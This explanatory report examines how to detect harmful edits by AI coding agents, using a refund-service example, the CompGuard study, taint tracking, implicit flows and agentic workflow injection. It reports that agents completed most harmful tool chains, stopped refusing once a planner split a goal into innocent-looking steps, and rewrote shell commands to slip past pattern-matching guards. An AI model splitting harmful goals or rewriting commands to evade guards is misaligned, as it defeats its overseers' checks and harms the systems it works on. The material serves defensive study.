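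Five scanners, including the code checkers Bandit and Semgrep and a language model acting as judge, found none of the 32 tools suspicious. Each tool is harmless by design, so the scanners were right about each one, and a better scanner that also checked one tool at a time should reach the same result. This confirms that checking whether each tool is suspicious on its own is the wrong test.

Without protection, the agents completed most of the harmful chains. Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 72.9 per cent of 354 chains (six runs failed for technical reasons), Gemini 3.7 Flash 79.4 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 84.5 per cent. Shah and Kathrotia call this rise a scaling law, but three models from one family are little evidence for one. Many of the tasks read like routine work orders, so a high score often means that the agent followed instructions without noticing the harm. Gemini 3.8 Flash refused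 15.4 per cent of direct high-risk requests, but refusals fell to zero when a planning agent split the goal into innocent-looking steps for another agent.

Shah and Kathrotia also tested a reduced defence that only matched patterns in tool calls. The results for Gemini 3.5 Flash on the core chains were:

| Harmful chain | Completed without protection | Blocked by pattern matching | What carries the harm |
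|---|---|---|---|
| Sending out credentials | 94.3% | 2.9% | A secret copied through a scratch file |
| Installing a Git hook | 97.1% | 68.8% | Text that Git later runs |
| Injecting a shell command | 57.1% | 3.3% | Text that a test program runs |
| Overwriting database schema files | 94.3% | 8.6% | A list of file paths |
| Altering an automated build | 97.1% | 2.9% | Text that the build system later runs |
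| Weakening a security setting | 100% | 0% | A changed value |
| Raising database privileges | 94.3% | 11.4% | Text that the database runs |
| Opening a hidden network tunnel | 5.7% | 0% | A network command |

On average, pattern matching blocked 12.2 per cent. It did best on Git hooks, where the harmful write goes to a place with a fixed, well-known name. It blocked none of the chains that weakened a security setting, in which one tool logs a connection error and another turns off the check on the server's identity, apparently to fix the error.

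With shell commands, pattern matching seemed to make matters worse. On the 30 tasks that finished under both conditions, the agent succeeded 17 times without protection and 19 times with it, because it responded to the error messages by rewriting the command in a form the patterns did not match. The two-task difference could easily be chance, but any guard that checks command text is vulnerable to such rewriting.

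#### How CompGuard works

CompGuard combines restrictions in the operating system with a record of where data came from. Each tool declares in advance which files, network addresses and environment variables it needs. When the agent calls a tool, CompGuard grants it those permissions for that call only, and the Linux kernel enforces most of them, including on any program the tool starts. After the call, CompGuard ends the tool's processes, so anything that passes from one turn to the next has to go through files, the environment or the chat memory.

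The record is a provenance graph. Each node is a version of a file, with a new node for each turn in which the file changed, and the links show which data went into each version. In the credentials example, one link runs from the credentials file to the report and another from the report to the outgoing message. Before the message is sent, CompGuard searches backwards through the graph and blocks the message if it finds a secret that nobody has cleared for release. The same search identifies the tools that formed the chain, with 98.2 per cent precision.

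CompGuard splits configuration files into separate keys and labels each one, because a settings file often holds a password next to a harmless port number. A key counts as secret if its name contains a word such as "password" or "token", or if its value looks random enough to be a credential. With a single label for each file, CompGuard raised false alarms on 10 per cent of the harmless development tasks. Labelling each key cut this to 2 per cent. The two remaining false alarms came from certificates, whose text also looks random. CompGuard raised no false alarms in 615 tool calls from the cloud tasks.

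The full system stopped every chain that reached a restricted action, although two had small harmful effects before CompGuard ended the process. One sent 18 bytes to a local test address, and the other changed a local profile file. The system added about 61 microseconds to each tool call. Agents solved 98 per cent of the harmless development tasks with it and 91 per cent without it, mainly because they no longer ran out of turns on work outside the task.

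Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge several limits. When CompGuard can't parse a file's format, it gives the whole file one label. A tool that misuses a permitted file or local connection can act very briefly before CompGuard stops it. CompGuard doesn't cover data passed through the timing of events. Some web hosting arrangements can disguise where a connection goes. The kernel layer depends on Linux and would need different mechanisms on macOS and Windows.

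A more basic limit for the refund service is that the labels mark only secrets. Neither the name `max_refund` nor its new value, a round number, looks like a secret, so CompGuard would leave it unmarked and E1 would pass the label check. A tool's declared permissions might still stop the edit if they excluded `limits.yaml`. According to the paper, the provenance graph blocked all 35 chains that weakened a security setting, but a switch for a security check isn't a secret either, and the paper doesn't make clear which rule blocked those chains. The shop could still use per-key labels if the labels recorded who wrote each value.

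### Hidden calls and changed values

The study's results mix two problems that need different remedies. One is the hidden call, in which the agent runs a permitted command that starts a script, and the script does something the guard would have blocked. This is still control flow, because the forbidden operation runs on the agent's behalf, but the guard is checking at the wrong level. Enforcement in the operating system can fix it. CompGuard's kernel layer reduced successful shell injections to zero however the agent wrote the command, and Codex's sandbox also applies to the programs that a command starts.

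When an edit changes a value, as in E1, the forbidden operation runs for someone who is entitled to run it. Moving the guard into the operating system doesn't help, because every process is doing something it is allowed to do.

Most of the eight classes in the table concern hidden calls or text that later runs as code. A guard at the point where the code runs could still recognise a forbidden command. The chains that sent out credentials depend on data flow, but they concern confidentiality. Only the 35 chains that weakened a security setting closely resemble E1 and E2, and pattern matching missed all 35. This result is clear, but the evidence is narrow. Shah and Kathrotia chose the patterns themselves, and a pattern for that switch would presumably have caught some of the chains. The experiment shows how easily a list can omit an important setting. The call-graph argument is the stronger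 reason to expect function guards to miss changed values, because it holds however well someone writes the list.

Most of the tests also end with the agent's edit, so they don't measure what a trusted program later does with the changed value. The closest are 30 tasks in which the agent changes a test file or build setting and the harm appears in a later build. Without protection, Gemini 3.5 Flash completed only 8 of them, which suggests that delayed harm is harder for an agent to cause on purpose. This result is weak evidence about mistakes such as E3, because they happen without intent.

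Other work on agent security supports the distinction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* separates complete mediation, which requires checking every request, from secure information flow, which governs where data may go after a permitted request. It analyses eleven real attacks and attributes three to failed mediation and all eleven to failed information flow, although many of these were leaks of secrets. In one, Claude Code's approved commands included a network test that could carry stolen data out in the address it looked up. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, lists planted data, such as false values for financial parameters, separately from planted instructions. An agent that ignored every planted instruction could still copy a wrong number from a customer's message into an order.

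Function guards are still useful. A ban on calling `pay` stops the agent from paying anyone directly, adds almost no overhead and doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Such guards also work well where a dangerous target has a fixed name, as the result for Git hooks shows. A system that tracks data also needs them to work at all. Castro and colleagues had to stop attackers from altering the table of writers or jumping past the checks that used it. Similarly, labels on the refund limit would achieve nothing if the agent could call `pay` itself or rewrite the labels.

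## How does taint tracking trace an edit to an effect?

Taint tracking follows data from a source, where it enters a program, to a sink, which it must not reach. In the refund service, the sources are everything the agent changed, and the sink is the call to `pay`. If a value labelled U, for untrusted, reaches `pay`, the tracker raises an alarm.

The programming language Perl has had a simple form of taint tracking since at least 1989, at first only for scripts that run with more privileges than the person who starts them. In 1994, Perl 5 added a switch that turns on taint mode for other scripts. In this mode, Perl treats data from outside the script, including environment variables and file contents, as tainted. It stops the script before a tainted value can reach a dangerous operation such as a system command. Perl's usual database library checks queries for tainted values only if the programmer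 sets another option. Perl's list of dangerous operations doesn't include payments, so the shop would have to define `pay` as a sink, as it would with any general-purpose tracker.

### Choosing sources, rules and sinks

The sources are every line, settings key, environment variable and database column that the agent changed. For a settings file, comparing keys and values before and after the edit works better than comparing lines of text. The tracker then marks `max_refund` after E1 and only the log colour after E5. Comparing keys also covers deletions, which leave no new line to mark. If the agent deleted `max_refund` and the service fell back on a built-in limit, the tracker would still mark the key as changed.

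Two of the harmful edits might never appear in a code review, because E2 changes a variable on a running machine and E4 changes a row in a database. The harness has to supply the list of changes for these edits from its record of the agent's tool calls.

The main propagation rule is the join from Kolluri and colleagues' scheme, which the tracker applies at every assignment. After *x* := *f*(*y*, *z*),

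ℓ(*x*) = ℓ(*y*) ⊔ ℓ(*z*).

A constant written in the program has the label T, for trusted, so overwriting an untrusted variable with a constant makes it trusted again. Where two branches meet, each variable gets the join of its labels from both.

*Hybrid Information Flow Analysis for Programs with Arrays* (Barany, 2016) applies this rule to C programs. Each variable gets a companion variable that holds its label as 0 or 1. For the statement `z = x + y`, the tracker adds a line that combines the labels of `x` and `y` with "or" and stores the result as the label of `z`. The paper's labels mark secrets, but the arithmetic is the same for untrusted data.

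The sinks are the three arguments of `pay`, each of which must have the label T. Many trackers also recognise sanitisers, which are functions that make a value safe for a particular use, and remove the label from any value that passes through one.

### Repeating the pass until no label changes

One pass through a program is not always enough. Suppose a nightly job pays a queue of refunds and adds the fraction of a cent left over from each refund to the next one:

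```
carry = 0
for order in queue:
    payout = order.amount + carry
    pay(order.account, payout, mode)
    carry = order.leftover
```

Suppose also that the agent changed only the `leftover` column. On the first pass, `carry` starts as a constant, so `payout` gets T ⊔ T = T and the payment looks safe. The last line then sets the label of `carry` to U. On the second pass, `payout` gets T ⊔ U = U, and the tracker finds the flow into `pay`. A third pass changes nothing, so the tracker stops.

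A fixed point is a set of labels that another pass would leave unchanged. Parízek's lecture slides, *Static Analysis*, describe the method as starting at the bottom of the lattice and moving up until you reach a fixed point. Here the bottom is T, so the tracker starts with every label at T except those of the sources. Each pass can only change the label at a given line from T to U, and a program has a limited number of lines and variables, so the process must end. Starting from the bottom also ensures that the tracker marks no more data than the rules require.

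A worklist algorithm avoids repeating the whole pass when only a few labels have changed. It keeps a queue of statements to check, takes one at a time and recalculates its label. If the label has changed, the algorithm puts the statements that depend on it back in the queue. When the queue is empty, the tracker has reached the fixed point.

### Three of the edits by hand

With its reads written out, the refund function looks like this:

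```
1  mode    = env["PAYMENTS_MODE"]
2  limit   = settings["max_refund"]
3  amount  = orders[id].amount
4  account = orders[id].account
5  if amount <= limit:
6      pay(account, amount, mode)
```

E2 makes the environment variable a source, E3 the `amount` column and E4 the account number. Each of the first four lines sets one variable and leaves the others alone, so the labels develop as follows:

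| Line | Value | After E2 | After E3 | After E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `mode` | U | T | T |
| 2 | `limit` | T | T | T |
| 3 | `amount` | T | U | T |
| 4 | `account` | T | T | U |
| 6 | Arguments of `pay`: account, amount, mode | T, T, **U** | T, **U**, T | **U**, T, T |

All three edits raise an alarm at line 6. The tracker can also report the path, which for E3 runs from the `amount` column through line 3 to the second argument of `pay`. This tells a reviewer that the conversion to cents affects payments, so they can check whether `pay` expects cents. The tracker can't check this itself, and it would raise the same alarm if the agent had also correctly converted `pay` to cents. E1 would put U on `limit`, which is never passed to `pay`, so these rules miss it.

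### Every path before the merge, or one path during a run

A static tracker analyses a program without running it and follows every path. The shop can therefore use one before merging an agent's change into the main version of the code. A dynamic tracker labels real values while the program runs, and covers only the path that run takes.

A dynamic tracker can miss the flow in E3. Suppose the shop tests the edited service by refunding a 60-euro order. The database now holds 6,000 for that order, which is over the limit, so the function never calls `pay` and the tracker reports nothing. Only a test with an order of one euro or less would reveal the flow. A static tracker finds it without any test because it also follows the path where the comparison succeeds.

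The dynamic tracker handles E4 better than the static one. The agent changed the account number in one order. A static tracker can determine that line 4 reads an account number from the orders table, but not which order a customer will ask about, so it has to label every account number U. A dynamic tracker that keeps a label for each record could stop the refund on that one order and allow the others. Barany writes more generally that dynamic trackers reject fewer safe programs, and that they also let an unsafe program run as long as it stays on safe paths.

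In a dissertation on taint analysis, Ming writes that dynamic tracking is generally more accurate than static tracking, but slows programs down so much that it is impractical in many settings. Some dynamic trackers reduce the work by keeping fewer labels. Barany's tracker uses a single label for a whole array of numbers, so writing one marked value to the array marks every element.

Barany's tracker combines static and dynamic analysis. In C, a program can write to a variable through a pointer, which holds the variable's address, and that address may not be known until the program runs. A static pass first finds the variables each such write might change. Code added to the program then updates the labels of all those variables during the run. The shop could instead use a static check on every merge and a dynamic check for edits such as E2 and E4 that reach the live service without a merge.

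### Working backwards from the payment

A tracker can also start at `pay` and find everything that influences it. Johnson (2013), in *Taint Nobody Got Time for Crash Analysis*, distinguishes a forward slice, the instructions that a chosen value influences, from a backward slice, the instructions that influence that value. In the refund service, a backward slice from line 6 leads to lines 1, 3 and 4, then to the carriers those lines read, and then to whatever writes to those carriers.

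| Argument of `pay` | Carrier | What reviewers should protect |
|---|---|---|
| `mode` | `PAYMENTS_MODE` | The file or script that sets the variable when the service starts |
| `amount` | `amount` column | The table's schema, scripts that convert it, and programs that write order amounts |
| `account` | Account number in the order record | Programs that write account numbers |

If the slice also includes the condition that decides whether `pay` runs, line 5 adds `max_refund` to the list. The log colour is not on the list, so the agent can change it freely.

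The shop can run a backward slice before the agent starts and use the result to fill in the agent's list of protected files. The shop needs to rerun the slice when the code changes, because a new line that reads another setting creates another carrier.

*TaintRadar* (Rizk, Ben Hmida and Eshete, 2026) describes a tool that traces data flow backwards through PHP web applications. The tool starts at a dangerous operation and extends each path one step at a time until it reaches data that an outsider controls. It ends a path where the data has passed through a suitable sanitiser. It also stops after visiting a set number of points in the program, so it can miss a flow in a very large application.

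Language models can use slices too. *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (2026) describes a test in which a model had tools that returned program slices and the data a given line depends on. The model used them to find a size calculation that could overflow in the library libxml2. Its first proposed patch closely resembled the maintainers' patch.

### Flows between programs that never call each other

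Trackers usually follow values along calls from one function to another. When a value passes through a carrier, the program that writes it and the program that reads it may never call each other, so the tracker has to add the missing edge from the write to the read.

The tracker can match settings and environment variables by name. If the agent changed `max_refund` in the settings file and line 2 reads a key called `max_refund`, the tracker connects the two. Matching is harder if the program builds the name as it runs, for example by joining "max_" to the type of transaction. A static tracker then has to treat the line as one that could read any key beginning with "max_".

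Some frameworks also use a configuration file to determine which function to run. A web framework's file might assign refund requests to `refund`, in which case no line of the shop's own code would contain the call. To follow the request, a tracker has to read the file and add the call that the framework will make. It has to do this again after every edit to the file, since an agent could assign the requests to a different function. Many frameworks rely on reflection, which finds and calls code by name at run time. Even careful tools have trouble with it. *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds, 2026) proves properties of taint flows only on the assumption that the program doesn't use reflection.

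#### Values stored in a database

Security researchers call a flow second-order when a program stores untrusted data and later reads it back for a sensitive operation. E4 is an example, with the order record as the store. *Static Detection of Second-Order Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (Dahse and Holz, 2014) presented the first automated static analysis for such flows. The analysis finds where an application writes to and reads from a database or a user's session data, then matches writes with reads that use the same location. Dahse and Holz used it to find 159 second-order flaws in six popular web applications.

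TaintRadar makes the same connection by reading the database's schema and the queries in the code. It adds an edge from a write *w* to a read *r* if

table(*w*) = table(*r*) and columns(*w*) ∩ columns(*r*) ≠ ∅,

provided that both queries handle data the tool considers unsafe. In other words, they have to use the same table and share at least one column. In a test on 19 PHP applications, Rizk and colleagues discovered 30 new flaws. But 27 of these were SQL injections, for which the tool doesn't use the database edges, so at most three came from following data through the database.

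TaintRadar treats numeric columns as safe because it looks for attacks in which text runs as code, and a number can't contain code. In E3, however, the harm comes from the number itself. Because `amount` is numeric, it would lose its label between the database and line 3, and the tool would miss the edit. E4 would lose its label only if the shop stores account numbers as integers rather than text. To use such a tool for payments, the shop would have to turn off the rule that numeric columns are safe.

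Dynamic trackers can also follow second-order flows if they store the taint label with the value. Kieżun, Guo and colleagues ran an application on sample inputs, tracked taint through its database accesses, and then altered the inputs to find out whether an attack was possible.

### Taint analysis of build workflows

A build workflow is a file of instructions for testing and releasing software automatically. On GitHub, a workflow is made up of jobs, and each job is made up of steps. An event such as a new bug report can start it. A step either runs shell commands or calls an action, which is a reusable package, often written by someone else. Steps pass data to one another through environment variables and named outputs, so a tracker must handle several of the gaps above in a single file.

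Muralee, Koishybayev and colleagues (2023), in *Argus*, presented the first static taint tracker for these workflows. Its sources are the parts of an event that an outsider can control, such as the text of a bug report or the name of a branch. The number of the report is not a source, because GitHub assigns it. The sinks are the places where a workflow runs commands. Argus works in four stages:

1. It analyses each action once and stores a summary of which inputs reach which outputs and commands.
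2. It converts the workflow into a graph of jobs, each with its steps in order.
3. It goes through the graph, adding to a list of tainted variables. When a step calls an action, Argus uses the stored summary.
4. It raises an alarm if a command uses a tainted variable.

A single pass over the jobs is sufficient here, because GitHub doesn't allow jobs to depend on one another in a circle.

One of the flaws it found was in the project Dynamo. The workflow copied the text of a bug report into an environment variable and passed the variable to an action that replaced the quotation marks in the text. A later step used the result in a shell command. The replacement blocked one way of inserting a command but left another open. To find this flaw, a tool has to track the text from the action's input to its output, and the action's code is in a different repository.

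Muralee and colleagues ran Argus on 2,778,483 workflows, and it raised alarms on 27,465. They checked 5,643 of the alarms by hand and confirmed 5,298, or 94 per cent. Of these, 4,307 could have let an attacker compromise the repository. Argus found more than seven times as many flaws as two scanners that only matched patterns. Pattern matching also did poorly in the CompGuard tests. The likely reason in both cases is that a pattern covers one step, while the flaw extends over several. Argus can't analyse actions packaged as Docker containers, which made up about 30 per cent of the actions in the data, and it ignores conditions in the code that might block an attack.

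GitHub has since added taint tracking for workflows to its own scanner, CodeQL. According to GitHub, CodeQL previously had a single query for this kind of flaw, and that query detected only simple cases.

#### Workflows that contain an agent

Many workflows now include an AI agent, for example to sort bug reports or review code. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) extends taint tracking to these workflows with a tool called TaintAWI. Its main example comes from the repository of OpenAI's Codex agent. One job put the title and text of each new report into Codex's prompt and asked for labels, such as "bug". The next job inserted Codex's answer into a command that applied the labels. Anyone who could file a report could therefore influence both the agent and the command.

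TaintAWI marks the outsider's text as tainted and follows it through environment variables, files and the outputs of steps and jobs. If the text reaches the prompt of an agent that can edit files or run commands, the tool records a possible flaw. It also treats everything the agent produces from that prompt as tainted, and records a second kind of flaw if this output reaches a sensitive operation later in the workflow.

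The analysis then checks whether an outsider could trigger the path. It counts a condition that lets only maintainers start the workflow as protection, but not a sentence in the prompt telling the agent to ignore planted instructions. Of the 1,033 AI-related actions that Wang and colleagues examined, only 21 had a setting to control who could start them.

TaintAWI flagged 519 flaws in 13,392 workflows, and Wang and colleagues confirmed that 496 were exploitable. They had reported 187 of the previously unknown flaws to maintainers. Of those maintainers, 26 had replied, and 24 cases had been accepted or fixed.

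Of the recent tools, TaintAWI is the closest to what the shop needs, because it follows an agent's output into later commands and settings. But it starts from text written by an outsider, so if an agent made E3 by mistake, without having read anything suspicious, TaintAWI would have no source to mark. The shop would have to treat the agent's output as a source in every case.

### Language models that supply the sources, sinks and summaries

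Someone has to tell a tracker what counts as a source or a sink, which takes knowledge of the project. A language model that reads the shop's code would probably recognise `pay` as a sink from its name, but a general-purpose list wouldn't include it. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) attributes both missed bugs and false alarms to predefined lists. Its tool, AdaTaint, uses a language model to propose sources and sinks from a project's functions, documentation and change history, then checks the proposals by symbolic analysis.

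Other tools combine a model with CodeQL. According to *TyPatch* (2026), IRIS uses a model to infer the sources and sinks and CodeQL to trace the flows between them across a whole repository. *QLPro* (2025) classifies sources and sinks by a vote among three answers from the model. TaintAWI also uses a model to identify which inputs of an action are prompts and which outputs come from the agent. When Wang and colleagues checked 100 of the model's descriptions by hand, they agreed with 95.9 per cent of the entries. Omissions matter more than false entries, because a sink missing from the list produces no alarm, so nobody has a reason to look for it.

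Kishor and colleagues at Amazon Web Services have the model guess the summaries that a tracker uses for library functions, then try to prove each guess correct. Working out a summary by ordinary taint analysis can take minutes, even if the result is short. In their example, a function that reads data and writes it to a log may involve thousands of statements, but its summary is only that the data flows to the log.

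The model reads the function's code and documentation, then proposes a summary. The checker has to prove that no input-to-output flow missing from the summary can occur. It first tries simple arguments, such as that nothing can flow into memory the function never changes or out of an input it never reads. If it can't rule out every missing flow this way, the checker analyses that function alone. It works out what conditions the called functions would have to satisfy, then checks those functions in the same way.

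The model produced 97 summaries for six large Go programs, and the checker proved them correct for 93 per cent of the functions they covered. With the summaries, the researchers proved nine security properties that the ordinary analysis had run out of time on, and the summaries added no false alarms. Each proof holds only for the version of the program that the checker analysed, so if an agent changes the code many times a day, the shop would have to repeat the check just as often.

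A model can also trace the flows itself. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis* (2026) tests this with an agent that reads decompiled Android apps. The study is preliminary and presents the agent as a possible complement to static tools. That role seems right for a guard on payments, since nobody can prove that the agent has followed every path.

Researchers have so far mostly used taint analysis to help agents write code changes, not to check the changes agents make. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) describes systems that trace untrusted input to a dangerous operation and give the result to a model, which writes a repair. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examines agents' edits to build files for quality problems such as duplicated code. Of 945 files, 66 had new problems after the agent's change. The study doesn't trace where the changed values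 go.

The shop would therefore have to build its own check from existing tools. The harness could list the keys, variables and columns that the agent changed, and a tracker such as CodeQL could treat these as sources and the arguments of `pay` as sinks. The shop's developers would still need to describe how the service reads its settings and its orders table.

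## What does taint tracking miss, and what does it flag needlessly?

Taint tracking misses E1 because the raised limit is never passed to `pay` and only decides whether `pay` runs. All three arguments keep the label T, so a tracker that follows only copied and computed values reports nothing, and the service makes a 2,500-euro payment that it would otherwise have refused.

Many settings work like `max_refund`. *Who is in Charge here?* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces a random sample of 705 configuration parameters from ten large systems, including MySQL, Nginx and HBase, to the places in the source code that use them. Of the 851 uses recorded, 222 were thresholds in a conditional branch. The database HBase, for example, stops all writes for more than a minute if the number of files in a store exceeds a configured limit. The share of settings that decide branches is probably higher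 than these figures suggest, because the paper counts some on/off switches in other categories.

A tracker of this kind can also miss edits that it seems to cover. In the refund function, `mode` is a copy of the environment variable, so E2 raises an alarm. But programs often translate such text into a constant of their own:

```
if env["PAYMENTS_MODE"] == "live":
    mode = LIVE
else:
    mode = TEST
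```

`LIVE` and `TEST` are constants in the shop's code, so `mode` has the label T whichever branch runs, and the tracker now misses E2. *Neutaint* (2019) gives a real example from TinyXML, a small program for reading XML files. TinyXML branches on the input to record an element's closing type, so most dynamic trackers lose the connection between the input and the recorded type.

The two versions of the refund function do the same thing, so whether the tracker catches E2 depends only on the programmer's style. The line between data and control is also partly a matter of choice. In *Explicit Secrecy*, Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues leave it to the designer of each programming language, and point out that C's conditional expression, which picks one of two values, could be classed as either. Asking whether a harmful edit works through data or through control is therefore misleading, and E1 works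 through both.

### Tracking decisions as well as values

An implicit flow is influence by deciding which branch of a program runs. To follow one, a tracker needs another label besides those on the values. This is the program-counter label, or *pc*, which records what data decided that the current instruction runs. (The program counter is the part of a processor that keeps track of the next instruction.) King, Hicks and colleagues, in *Implicit Flows*, describe the standard method, which comes down to four rules:

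1. At the start of the program, *pc* is T.
2. At a branch with the condition *c*, *pc* becomes *pc* ⊔ ℓ(*c*). It returns to its old value where the branches meet again.
3. After an assignment *x* := *e*, ℓ(*x*) = ℓ(*e*) ⊔ *pc*.
4. A call to a sink requires the label T for *pc* as well as for the arguments.

Applied to the refund function after E1, the rules give these labels:

| Line | What the tracker labels | Label | *pc* |
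|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `mode` | T | T |
| 2 | `limit` | U | T |
| 3 | `amount` | T | T |
| 4 | `account` | T | T |
| 5 | The condition `amount <= limit` | T ⊔ U = U | T |
| 6 | Arguments of `pay` | T, T, T | **U** |

The tracker raises an alarm at line 6 because untrusted data determines whether that line runs. It also catches E2 in the version with constants, since the third rule gives `mode` the label U.

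The second rule is harder to apply than it looks, because the tracker has to know where a branch ends. Suppose a programmer writes the check as an early exit:

```
if amount > limit:
    return
pay(account, amount, mode)
```

The call to `pay` is now outside the `if`, but it still runs only when the comparison is false, so *pc* has to stay at U until the function ends. The tracker therefore needs a map of the program's possible paths. Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld note in *We are Family* that this map is hard to recover from heavily optimised or deliberately obscured code. An alternative is to build labels into the hardware. SAFE, a computer design described in *A Verified Information-Flow Architecture* (Azevedo de Amorim, Collins and colleagues, 2016), attaches a label to the program counter and to every word of data.

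In E1, however, the tracker also blocks refunds that the new limit doesn't affect. A refund of 60 euros would go through whether the limit is 100 or 10,000, but the tracker blocks it because it depends on the same comparison. The service can't pay any refunds until someone approves the new limit.

### A branch that never runs

A dynamic tracker that applies these rules still has a gap. J. S. Fenton described it in the 1970s, and Denning later rewrote his example in ordinary program code. Here is a version for the shop, in which the agent controls a setting called `skip_review`:

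```
hold = True
release = True
if skip_review:
    hold = False
if hold:
    release = False
if release:
    pay(account, amount, mode)
```

The service pays only if `skip_review` is true, so the agent's setting decides the payment. The tracker follows the two possible runs like this:

| After | `skip_review` is false | `skip_review` is true |
|---|---|---|
| The first `if` | `hold` is true, label T | `hold` is false, label U |
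| The second `if` | `release` is false, label T | `release` is true, label **T** |
| The third `if` | No payment | Payment, no alarm |

In the run where the program makes the payment, it skips the line `release = False` because of the untrusted value in `hold`. The tracker can label an assignment only when the program executes it, so `release` keeps the label T from the program's second line, and the payment doesn't appear to depend on anything the agent wrote.

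The same gap exists in CaMeL, a well-known defence for AI agents in which a language model writes a program from the user's request and an interpreter runs it while tracking labels. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which presents the LLMbda calculus, illustrates the gap with an imagined agent that manages a customer's account. If the program sends an email only when the secret balance is above some threshold, CaMeL blocks it. But if the program first records the result of that comparison in a variable, by skipping a branch that would have changed the variable, CaMeL leaves the variable labelled as public and lets the email go out. The shop example shows the same problem for integrity instead of secrecy.

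The usual remedy is a rule that Austin and Flanagan introduced, called no-sensitive-upgrade. A program may assign to *x* only if

*pc* ⊑ ℓ(*x*),

so it may not write to a trusted variable inside a branch that untrusted data decided. In the shop's example, the tracker stops the program at `hold = False`, because *pc* is U and `hold` is T. If `skip_review` is false, the program runs to the end without paying. The agent can no longer cause the payment either way.

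The policy can still stop the program, though, and stopping it reveals information. Like most such systems, the one by Garby and colleagues allows a leak of up to one bit per run. In CaMeL, however, an ordinary loop outside the tracked part retries the program after the policy blocks it. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret one bit at a time.

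No-sensitive-upgrade also stops harmless programs. In an example from Balliu and colleagues, a program stores the user's location in a temporary variable if the user is in a certain area, and never sends it anywhere. The rule stops this program at the assignment. A milder version, permissive upgrade, allows the assignment, marks the variable as partly leaked, and stops the program only if it uses the variable later.

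Barany's tracker avoids stopping the program. It handles branches much as it handles writes through a pointer, by updating the label of every variable that either branch could change. In the shop's example, `release` would get the label U even if the program skipped `release = False`, and the tracker would raise an alarm at `pay`. The tracker needs the source code to do this, which the shop has. A fully static tracker that uses the program-counter label doesn't have this gap, because it examines both branches.

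### Three guarantees of different strength

Three definitions state what these trackers guarantee. They were written for secrets, but they also work for integrity if "untrusted" replaces "secret". Each one concerns whether, when only some of the instructions from a program run are kept, changing the untrusted inputs could change the output of those instructions.

| Guarantee | What it keeps | Detects E1 | Detects the skipped assignment |
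|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit secrecy | The assignments and outputs that ran | No | No |
| Observable secrecy | The same, plus the conditions that decided them | Yes | No |
| Noninterference | The whole program, including branches that didn't run | Yes | Yes |

For E1, explicit secrecy reduces the refund function to lines 1 to 4 followed by a plain call to `pay`. Changing `max_refund` has no effect on that shortened program, so the run passes. Observable secrecy keeps the comparison at line 5, so a lower limit would prevent the payment.

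This result depends on treating a missing payment as a different output. The formal definition in Balliu and colleagues compares the values a program outputs and ignores whether it outputs anything. This simplification is common when protecting secrets, where leaking one bit per run may be tolerable. A shop can't use it, because E1 changes whether a payment happens.

Agent defences offer different guarantees. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents a defence called FIDES and proves that it provides explicit secrecy for confidential data. The guarantee leaves out flows through decisions, as a compromise between security and usability.

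The trackers form a strict order. Balliu and colleagues prove that if a tracker with no-sensitive-upgrade accepts a run, a tracker for observable secrecy accepts it too, and so does a plain taint tracker. The definitions themselves don't line up so neatly, as this code shows:

```
if mode == "live":
    m = mode
else:
    m = "live"
pay(account, amount, m)
```

Here `m` is always "live", so the agent can't change the payment by changing `mode`, and the program satisfies noninterference. But when the first branch runs, the program copies the agent's value into the payment, which violates explicit secrecy, so even the simplest taint tracker would raise a false alarm.

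### How often each kind of flow matters

The stronger guarantees are only worth enforcing if real programs contain the flows that weaker ones miss. Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*, looked for such flows in 56 programs, each with at least one known security problem. They ran each program on test inputs, some of which triggered the attack, and counted explicit flows, implicit flows through a branch that ran, and hidden flows through a branch that didn't. Their monitor kept running after a violation to count the flows in the rest of the run.

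| Programs | Security problem | Weakest tracking that found it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | An outsider can inject code | Explicit flows |
| 20 | An outsider can make text matching extremely slow | Explicit flows |
| 7 | The program reveals old contents of its memory | Explicit flows |
| 10 | A web page identifies the visitor's device or browsing history | Branches that ran |

All but one of the programs contained explicit flows. Only five contained hidden flows, and no security problem in the set required tracking them. The ten web pages leaked information entirely through decisions, for example by measuring text width to work out which fonts the visitor has installed.

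Tracking more kinds of flow also took more computation. When the monitor tracked only explicit flows, the share of assignments that involved marked data was 45 per cent smaller than when it also tracked branches. For the web pages and the slow text matching, including branches more than doubled the number of operations the monitor handled. It also produced extra alarms, all false, in five of the server-side programs.

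These results suggest that a guard against untrusted input needs to track only explicit flows, given what the researchers counted as harm. Staicu and colleagues imagine adding a call that runs text as code to one program. Untrusted data decides whether the call happens but doesn't affect the text, so they would count an alarm about the call as false. This makes sense for code injection, where the danger is in the text. In E1, the arguments are also trusted and the decision is untrusted, but the decision causes the harm. The study is therefore good evidence about injection but provides little evidence about refund limits.

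Staicu and colleagues also don't claim that their programs are representative. Other researchers had discovered all the attacks, and if those researchers mostly used tools that follow explicit flows, the sample would favour problems that such tools can find.

*Mystra* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dynamic tracker for injection flaws that leaves out implicit flows. The paper cites research that found no benefit from tracking them for this type of flaw, and an earlier tool that ran 36.7 times slower when it tracked them. The *Mystra* tracker found 95.5 per cent of 493 known flaws in JavaScript packages. It raised no alarms when the researchers repeated the attacks on 141 packages whose developers had fixed the flaw.

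### When labels spread too far

Over-tainting means marking so much data as untrusted that harmless work is blocked. Whether this happens depends on what each label covers. E5, which changes only the colour of log messages, is an example.

E5 makes `max_refund` untrusted along with the log colour if each file has only one label. This stops refunds only if the tracker also follows decisions. Coarse labels are therefore much more disruptive when combined with a program-counter label. A shop would end up with both if it fixed the problem with E1 and changed nothing else.

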